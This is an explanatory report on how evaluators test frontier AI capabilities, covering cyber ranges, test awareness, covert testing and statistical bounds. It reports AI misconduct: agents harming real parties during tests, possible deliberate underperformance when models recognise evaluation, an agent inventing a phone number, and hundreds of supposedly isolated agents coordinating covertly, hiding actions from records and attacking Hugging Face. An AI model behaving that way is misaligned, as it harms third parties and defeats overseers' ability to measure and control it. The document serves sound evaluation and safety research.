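Hacking challenges usually test one skill at a time on a single practice system. In a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute was moving to whole simulated networks because isolated challenges were too simple and lacked the monitoring that real defenders use.

The Last Ones is one of these networks, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The test covers movement between machines, which our evaluator's 200 website tasks didn't, but it doesn't cover the break-in because the model begins with access to the network.

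The simulation is easier than a real attack. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. NIST adds that the network contains an intentional attack path, whereas a real attacker may find no route to the goal.

UK AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's three complete attacks only that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. How relevant the result is to the official depends on the hospital. A clinic with outdated software and nobody watching the network resembles The Last Ones much more than a large hospital with its own security team does.

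*AgentCyberRange* provides some evidence of how defences affect an attack. The AI agents it tested could disguise malicious code well enough to get past the defences on a machine, but under defensive pressure they left warning signs that a real security team could have used to stop the attack.

Sperisen and colleagues want evaluators to include active defenders in their tests, but warn that this makes the tests much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They add that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI gives to defenders.

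A simulation can also understate the danger. GLM-5.2 usually stalled around step 11, and UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A criminal who could do that step by hand might let the model continue from there. Evaluators could test for this by starting some runs from later steps.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. In 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on an existing network and a new one to compare the two. During this work, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators therefore have good reason to leave some real-world features out of a test, but they should list them.

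### The version tested and the version in use

Two reports can use the same model name for different versions. After its April report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint from Anthropic. UK AISI reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. It also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed, in three of ten attempts.

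The difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence alone. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, and UK AISI concludes that later versions of a model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates. A reader who relied on the April report would have believed that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

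An update can also make a model worse at some tasks. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set of tests, even though their average scores rose. The official therefore can't tell from an announcement of improved "overall performance" whether hacking ability went up or down.

The report should identify the checkpoint and the test date. The official can then ask the developer whether it has trained the model further or changed its tools or safeguards since then. If the developer won't answer, the official shouldn't assume that the result applies to the current product.

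### Whether models recognise tests

A model may recognise that it is being tested and perform differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this recognition, explains that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a capability test, the main worry is that the model might perform below its ability.

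There is good evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent in an isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running it.

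The evidence that recognition lowers capability scores is much weaker. Anthropic's figure comes from tests of behaviour, and a model may still perform at its full ability when it recognises that it might be in a test. None of these findings measures the size of any drop in capability scores.

Evaluators can look in reasoning traces for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested, though these are imperfect evidence. They can also check whether models can tell test transcripts from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Those tests measured tendencies, not capabilities, and a hacking challenge that asks for a hidden flag would be harder to disguise.

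Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by comparing a model's score with its results on similar tasks and investigating surprisingly low scores. UK AISI has also evaluated ten methods of detecting such underperformance. A report should state whether the evaluator looked for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, and give the results. If the report doesn't mention this, readers can't assume that the evaluator checked.

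### When strong elicitation overstates ordinary use

Better elicitation brings a test closer to what a determined expert could achieve, and possibly further from what most people will get. Suppose the health ministry also wants to know whether a chatbot gives patients sound advice. If an evaluator lets the model try hundreds of answers and counts the best, the score will be too high, because a patient usually reads one answer.

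The AI Security Institute recommended in 2024 that evaluators match the test to the person in the threat model. If the concern is an inexperienced user, the prompts should reflect that inexperience and could come from recorded conversations with such users. Evaluators should use stronger elicitation when the concern is a skilled attacker.

The difference between experts and ordinary users can shrink quickly. In the RAND studies, people using 2025 chatbots failed challenges that anyone who could install Claude Code could complete a few months later. A set-up that only a specialist could build at the time of the test may become a standard product while people still rely on the report. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test under strong conditions, even when few current users could reproduce them.

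McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should test capabilities at both high and low budgets, because high-budget results indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve and low-budget results indicate how accessible a capability is. The official could use the high-budget results to plan the hospital's defences and the score for first answers to judge the chatbot for patients.

Cost helps to show which attackers could achieve the stronger result. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. UK AISI reports that a full run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At that price, a model that succeeded in three of ten attempts would cost about $283 per completed attack, which would deter few criminals expecting a ransom from a hospital.

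## Searching for capabilities that no test plan listed

Better test conditions improve the tests an evaluator has chosen, but they don't add tests that nobody thought of. A coverage map also misses any capability that isn't on its reference list. For example, the EU code's list of 14 capabilities doesn't include what several hundred AI agents can do together, so a map based on that list won't show that tests for it are missing.

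Gaikwad describes two other fields that made this mistake. For roughly twenty years, academic cryptographers judged security systems by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines in 1993, he found that thieves had exploited faulty implementations, careless installation and human procedures, and had almost never broken the mathematics. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Both kinds of test were sound for what they covered, but more cryptanalysis, or more calibration on the same volunteers, would not have exposed these problems.

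### A second set of tests

The simplest way to look for capabilities outside one evaluator's test plan is to have a second evaluator test the same model. The second evaluator chooses benchmarks before seeing any results, runs them, and looks for places where the two sets of results differ.

CAISI (2026) made such a comparison in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent. The first three benchmarks do not appear in DeepSeek's report.

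| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
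| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead in science and mathematics, but it is 14 to 17 points behind on the three benchmarks missing from the developer's report.

DeepSeek may have picked tests on which its model did well, or the model may have seen similar public problems in training. A developer could also overrate its model in good faith by relying on SWE-Bench Verified, an older public test that separates some models less well than PortBench does. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, comes within six points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified but falls 19 points behind on PortBench.

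CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. An evaluator with enough benchmarks could report almost any lag by picking among them, and CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. Outsiders can partly check the commitment by comparing reports. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 lists eight of the same nine benchmarks, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench. The change is reasonable, but it means the overall scores in the two reports are based on somewhat different tests.

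The eight-month figure is less certain than the scores. CAISI's overall score weights five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only benchmark listed for abstract reasoning, so one set of puzzles may account for a fifth of the result. The model's hacking score is only an estimate. CAISI also limited PortBench and CTF-Archive to 1 million weighted tokens per task, which is small compared with the budgets in UK AISI's hacking tests, and the gap could be wider or narrower with a larger budget. A fault in CAISI's set-up is less likely, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

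A private benchmark is expensive to build, but evaluators can reuse it for many models. The main weakness of a second set of tests is that it still covers only the capabilities someone chose to list. CAISI's tests showed that the developer's list overstated the model's general ability, but they could not have revealed a skill at persuasion or at helping with biological weapons, because neither was among the five domains tested.

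### Covert tests of public products

An evaluator who negotiates access has to agree on a scope with the developer. A covert tester opens an ordinary account and can test any subject without giving the developer a chance to prepare. The tester also sees the product with all its usual safeguards in place.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of such tests in November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario involving conventional explosives and the other two to one involving economic harm. All four platforms sometimes blocked the investigators, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account. Yet in less than 12 hours, each one supplied information that could help an attacker. GAO withheld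 the prompts.

The subject matters for coverage because conventional explosives are not among the EU code's four named risks or the examples CAISSI gives of its own focus. An evaluator working from either source could have produced a complete coverage map that left them out.

The evidence is thin. According to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. Even if such attempts succeeded only half the time, four independent attempts would all succeed one time in 16.

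According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic also objected that nobody had tried the same task without AI. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but emphasises that the models assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Without a comparison group, that time saving is only an estimate. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so the plans were not entirely the models' work. The tests are therefore better evidence about safeguards than about how much the models add to an attacker's abilities.

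Averages can hide the failures that covert testers look for. One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. Such rough proportions can leave out the few harmful answers that an attacker needs.

Starting a covert test takes little more than an account and some hours of work. Checking the results is harder. GAO needed experts to judge whether the plans were viable, and about half a year passed between the tests and their publication. By then, all four companies said they had improved their products. OpenAI reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model refused the prompts that had led to three answers falling short of company policy.

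The method also cannot test unreleased models or show which safeguard failed. The results may depend on the type of account used. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it treats paid American accounts, the kind used in the test, as lower risk than free or foreign ones. Outsiders cannot repeat GAO's work because GAO has good reason to keep the prompts secret.

### Long tasks in the real world

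An evaluator can also give an agent a long, realistic task and study everything it does along the way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. The evaluator chooses one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, and the agent usually works with real websites and services. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test, such as a CAPTCHA. Afterwards, the evaluator reads the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

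In their own trial, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it could not find login details it had stored. The logs showed behavior that a programming benchmark would not have scored, such as inventing a telephone number for Apple's review form and finding a cheaper way of working without being asked. The result also suggested that agents might flood app stores with spam, a new risk that the researchers reported to Apple four weeks before they published.

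The trial cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of this writing the app and the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Larger projects cost more. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have agents build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run.

Such a trial can show that an agent can do something, but a single success gives little idea of how often it would succeed. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. Readers can also miss things, even when AI tools help them search, because the logs of a long task may contain hundreds of millions of tokens.

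The evaluator still chooses the task, so the search covers only the capabilities that come up during that task. For harmful tasks, the official would need a simulated hospital network, which is less realistic, and realism is part of what makes the method useful.

### Letting a model propose the tests

People run out of ideas, and their time is expensive. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tests for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. The process runs in a loop:

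1. The scientist receives a random sample of the tasks in an archive, which at first contains only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes the code that sets and scores it.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if the overlap is too great.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability, and consistent failure as a discovered weakness.
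5. The task joins the archive, and the loop starts again.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter. These fell into 25 groups, such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. Each task cost about $0.10, so the whole run cost about $130 if that figure covers only the tasks that passed, or $500 if it covers every round.

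The researchers asked people to check the results. The participants judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring. When the scorer was wrong, it more often accepted a bad answer than rejected a good one. It agreed with people less on very difficult tasks, which is a problem because an unexpected dangerous skill would probably involve something difficult.

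About 20 percent of proposals were still new at the end of the run, compared with an average of 27 percent over all 5,000 rounds, so a longer run would evidently have found many more new tasks. But the 1,330 tasks do not necessarily represent separate capabilities, since many may draw on the same few skills.

The results also depend on which model proposes the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist and GPT-4o was still the subject, the run produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Some were stranger, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models.

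The experiments covered only single written answers, so they could not have found an ability that requires tools, many steps or other agents. Such abilities include most of what the hospital official cares about. A scientist model trained to refuse dangerous requests might also avoid proposing dangerous tasks, in which case an evaluator would need a version without that training.

Gaikwad argues that automated testing cannot detect when a harm is missing from its own list. This applies only partly here, because the scientist model has no fixed list, but its training data may limit it in a similar way. If that data contains little about how hospitals in rural Nigeria work, the model is unlikely to suggest a test that depends on such knowledge.

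*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a later method that lets an evaluator estimate performance across a domain from fewer runs. A model divides the domain into narrower capabilities, and a technique called active learning selects which of them to test. This could help evaluators cover a broad domain that is already in a test plan, but it is less suited to finding domains the plan omits, because someone has to name the domain first.

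### Checking incidents against test plans

An incident can reveal a capability that no evaluator thought of. An evaluator can list what the AI system did during the incident and look for an earlier test of each action. Any action without a closely matching test is a candidate for adding to the test plan.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case because outside investigators have described it in detail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably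 could not have reached, even in a very long run, but adds that it is hard to be certain without further experiments.

The agents were taking a hacking benchmark at the time. A coverage map of that benchmark would have marked offensive cyber as tested, but it probably would not have listed the number of agents as a test condition, because each agent was supposed to work alone.

| What the agents did | Earlier test that came close | Important difference |
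|---|---|---|
| Broke into a company's systems and moved through them | UK AISI's simulated networks | No active defenders |
| Worked together in their hundreds | Hundreds of agents writing a web browser | The organisers arranged the cooperation |
| Disguised some of their actions in the records | METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | A person carried out the attacks |

The survey by Kapoor and colleagues appeared two months before the attack and is, by its own account, incomplete. The closest published precedent it includes for the scale of the attack is the browser project, in which agents produced about a million lines of code. The survey also mentions a "village" in which several agents pursue shared goals. So cooperation among hundreds of agents was not new in July. But in both projects the organisers had set up the agents to work together, and neither project tested whether agents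 that were supposed to be isolated would find each other and organise themselves.

A test with ten agents and ten solvable tasks could easily have missed this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part on the board. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an unsolvable task by mistake.

According to METR, OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before the attack. It is unclear how much the company understood at the time. An outside evaluator with access to training records might have noticed the boards and added groups of agents to its test plan before the attack. Without that access, even specialists had little reason to expect the attack, which one of the investigators called "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

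Investigations of this kind are expensive. This one used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

An incident report also has coverage gaps. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the agreed questions left out the earlier use of message boards in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. The report can therefore justify adding a row to a map, but not removing the row for a capability it doesn't mention.

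Incidents are most useful for finding new questions. The Hugging Face incident combined the agents' skills, their inclination to cheat, and weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated them, and a capability test would have to separate these. Learning from incidents also depends on someone noticing and publicising the harm. Gaikwad notes that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so an incident at a clinic in a Bengali-speaking district is less likely to appear in them.

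### Flaw reports from users and researchers

Many of the unexpected things that models do never become incidents, but a user or researcher who sees one may report it to the developer or to a public database. An evaluator can read these reports, identify the capability involved in each, and add a row to the map for any that is missing. This requires little besides staff time.

The reports are hard to collect, though. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allow anonymous reports. Developers accept reports only about their own products, and organisations rarely pass on what they receive, so someone who finds a flaw in several models has to report it several times. The forms ask for between seven and 53 pieces of information, but most identify the model only by name or leave further details to free text. An evaluator may therefore not be able to tell which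 version behaved strangely, or whether it had access to tools.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations to develop FLARE-AI, a common form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. It should reduce duplicated work and make reports easier to compare, but it cannot change who files them. People are more likely to report a malfunction than a skill, and a criminal who discovers a useful ability will not report it. The health ministry could fill part of this gap by inviting hospital staff to report in their own languages, including on things a model did surprisingly well.

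### Estimating how much nobody has found

None of these methods shows when to stop searching. If two teams have searched separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many capabilities remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

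Suppose two teams look for capabilities that could help a criminal attack a hospital. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 6 in common, so together they have found 29. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all such capabilities, the total would be 15 / 0.30 = 50, and both teams would have missed about 21 of them. The general formula for estimating the total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number in common.

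This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, which gives (21 × 16 / 7) − 1 = 47 and leaves an estimated 18 capabilities not yet found. The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 10, so a rough 95 percent range runs from the 29 capabilities already found to about 67.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

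| Findings in common | Found by the two teams together | Simple estimate of the total | With Chapman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 83 |
| 6 | 29 | 50 | 47 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | about 30 |

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every capability is equally easy to find. The first assumption fails if the teams think alike. Suppose the true total is 50, but both teams start from the same published threat list and therefore have 10 findings in common instead of 6. The formula then gives a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so they would conclude that only 5 remain, when the real number is 25.

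Differences in difficulty have the same effect, because both teams find the obvious capabilities, which increases the overlap, and both miss the obscure ones. In the extreme case, if neither team runs more than one agent at a time, neither can find a capability that requires a group of agents, and the formula estimates only the number of single-agent capabilities.

Two runs of automated discovery with the same scientist model would be a particularly bad pair to compare. Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs ended with similar collections of tasks. If an evaluator treated two such runs as independent teams, the large overlap would suggest that little remained to be found, even though a fifth of the model's proposals were still new when the run stopped.

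The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the subject between them, which reduces the overlap, or if they describe the same capability in different words and nobody notices the match. The teams should therefore agree on what counts as one capability and test the same model version, but not share ideas until both have finished.

Teams in the same field usually share training and reading, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The official should treat 47 as a cautious minimum and choose a third team unlike the first two. Hospital technicians, fraud investigators and speakers of local languages would be better choices than more AI researchers. If most of what the third team finds is new, the first estimate was too low, even if its range was narrow.

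## What a test result says about what was not tested

Officials will have to act on results from a limited set of tasks, no matter how many teams search for capabilities. Successes on those tasks are more informative than failures. If a model takes control of a practice computer, the evaluator knows it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, the evaluator knows only that this effort did not find the capability.

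*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the 41 Chrome flaws that UK AISI and CAISI later used for Kimi K3. With basic tools and three runs per flaw, GPT-5.5 never reached the benchmark's last milestone, arbitrary code execution. It also failed on every flaw when the researchers added reminders to keep working. But with Codex, OpenAI's command-line software, it succeeded on one flaw, in a run that cost $17.80. An evaluator who had tried only the first two set-ups would have seen nearly 250 runs without a success.

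A more elaborate set-up can also make a model look worse. With the same reminders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got past the early stages of an attack on 8 flaws, down from 16, partly because more of its runs ended early with connection errors.

ExploitBench generates a new random code for each of three scoring rounds, and the model's attack must write that code to a place that ordinary web scripts cannot reach. The attack must work in all three rounds. A success is therefore convincing, but an attack that works two times out of three scores as a failure.

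A model's failure on a test is still evidence that it lacks the capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can move through a hospital network. A failure lowers that probability to about 17 percent if the test would catch the ability 80 percent of the time, but only to about 44 percent if the test would catch it 20 percent of the time. Apollo Research points out that evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they tried, so the official has to estimate the detection rate from the test conditions.

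### What 0 of 41 and 1 of 10 support

In July 2026 Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20, according to NIST. Zero successes do not mean that the true success rate is zero. If the model succeeds on a share p of tasks like these, the chance that it fails all 41 is (1 − p)^41. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

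(1 − p)^41 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) = 0.070

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 7 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/41 = 7.3 percent. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tasks, all failed | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 41 | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
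| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An evaluator who wants to show that a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time needs about 300 tasks with no successes.

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. The 95 percent interval for its true success rate is about 0.3 to 45 percent. A model at the low end would have a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model at the high end would have the same chance of succeeding at most once. An attacker would need about two attempts on average to complete the attack at a 45 percent success rate, but hundreds at 0.3 percent.

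Ten attempts is also a small sample for comparing models. The two most reliable models had completed the same network in six and seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model with six, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Average progress is better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, because Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

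### The tasks these bounds apply to

Both calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the reader cares about. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a February 2026 publication on statistics for AI evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because a different sample of questions could have given a different score. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not in the wider population. The 7 percent bound applies to the wider population.

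ExploitBench covers a narrow set of flaws. All 41 are in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and all were reported in 2024 or later. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. Any bound drawn from its results therefore does not apply to finding an unknown flaw or attacking an old hospital server.

The 41 flaws are also not fully independent. In Lee and Brumley's tests, several public models made progress beyond a crash on flaws in one family, which involves a code format called WebAssembly, but none did so on flaws in the component that compiles web scripts while they run. A model that fails on one flaw tends to fail on others in the same family. If the 41 flaws provide only as much information as 15 independent ones, the upper bound rises from 7 to 18 percent.

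The result on The Last Ones is even narrower, because all ten attempts were on the same network. The interval from 0.3 to 45 percent is for Kimi K3's chance of success on its next attempt at that network. It doesn't cover other networks of the same kind, because the evaluators tested only one.

Whether an evaluator learns more from new tasks or repeated attempts depends on whether results vary more between tasks or between attempts at the same task. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others, so adding questions would be especially useful. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the models more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, so repeated attempts would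 help more.

When a domain is untested, n is 0 and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for every p, so the results exclude no success rate. In the hospital example, failing all 200 website tasks would limit the model's success rate on similar website tasks to about 1.5 percent, but its success rate at moving between machines could still be as high as 100 percent. UK AISI likewise says readers cannot draw inferences about other capabilities from its comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking.

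### Predicting results on untested tasks

Evaluators who want to draw conclusions about untested tasks need a theory that connects those tasks to the ones they tested. Burden distinguishes performance from capability. A performance score, such as solving 80 percent of a set of mazes, is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the mazes were. A capability measure, such as the largest maze the model can reliably solve, can be used to predict its results on new mazes.

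CAISI's overall scores are capability measures in this sense. They come from item response theory, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. CAISI collects the results of many models on many tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. On its scale, a model whose ability is D points above a task's difficulty succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

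| Model's ability compared with the task's difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 800 points below | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 400 points below | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 points above | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 points above | 100 to 1 | 99% |

With this theory, an evaluator can predict how a model would do on a task that it has never attempted but other models have. The evaluator estimates the task's difficulty from the other models' results, and the model's ability from its own results on other tasks. CAISI estimated part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score this way.

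Evaluators cannot apply the method to a task that no model has attempted, because the task's difficulty is unknown. Asking experts to estimate it may not help much. NIST compared the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA Diamond, the expert science test, with how hard the same questions were for 22 models, and found that the two were only weakly related. Different things may be hard for people and models, or the writers may have misjudged how hard the questions were even for people.

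The theory also makes the strong assumption that every task depends on the same θ, so a model with a higher score must have a better chance on every task in every domain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines benchmarks using a similar single number, states this assumption and says it is not strictly true. For example, one model may be better than another at programming but worse at understanding images.

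### Is one number enough?

The main evidence for the assumption is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each of its benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings matched. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

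Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that scores on 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79 and that one underlying component accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75 percent, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Both studies used data from the company Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

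Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among people aged 5 to 25, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated, but height doesn't help predict which of two adults has the larger vocabulary. Similarly, a model from 2026 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5 percent to 59.6 percent. A substantial general factor remains, but the correlations overstate how well a general score distinguishes two models from the same month.

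Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Using three underlying factors gave slightly better predictions than using one, reducing squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The improvement disappeared with some prediction methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline second component, on which models score highly if they are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, other studies have reached different conclusions about whether models have one underlying ability or several, partly because the choice of tests affects the answer.

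These studies mostly concern ordinary skills. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, following instructions and professional work. A general score may predict dangerous capabilities less well than ordinary skills, because developers can deliberately strengthen or weaken those capabilities. For example, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws.

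Kimi K3 has this kind of uneven profile. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its general index in July, and first on a test of automating office software. Yet it produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, where the leading models averaged 20. A prediction of its hacking ability based on the office software test would have been too high. The general index was a better guide to how it compared with GLM-5.2, which scored lower on both the index and ExploitBench.

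Even within cyber security, a model's score on one kind of test can mislead about its performance on another. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on a simulated network called The Last Ones.

NIST calculated Kimi K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted allowed only a selective set of tests. The other models' scores draw on more tasks from more areas of hacking. NIST gives Kimi K3's score a wider margin of error to reflect the small number of tasks, but that margin does not account for whether exploiting a browser is representative of hacking in general. For the official, the single completed attack on a simulated network is more relevant than the overall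 score.

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman), a post on CAISI's research blog, lists generalisation between domains as an open question and acknowledges that some evaluation results are unjustifiably generalised beyond the test setting. A single score gives a reasonable first guess about how a model will perform on the kinds of task that went into the score, but it is weak evidence for leaving a dangerous capability untested.

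### The argument from inability

Developers and evaluators often want to conclude from failed tests that a model cannot cause a certain harm. Their reasoning has this form:

1. To cause the harm, someone needs the model to have capability X.
2. Test T is easier than X, so any model capable of X can pass T.
3. The model fails T under full elicitation.
4. Therefore the model is not capable of X.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a detailed template for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. In this template, "inability" means that the model could not do a given task even without safeguards.

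*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a model that is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", but also lists refusal training among the supporting evidence. This definition excludes refusals, because a model that refuses may still have the capability.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but warns that it might not be sound even for near-term systems.

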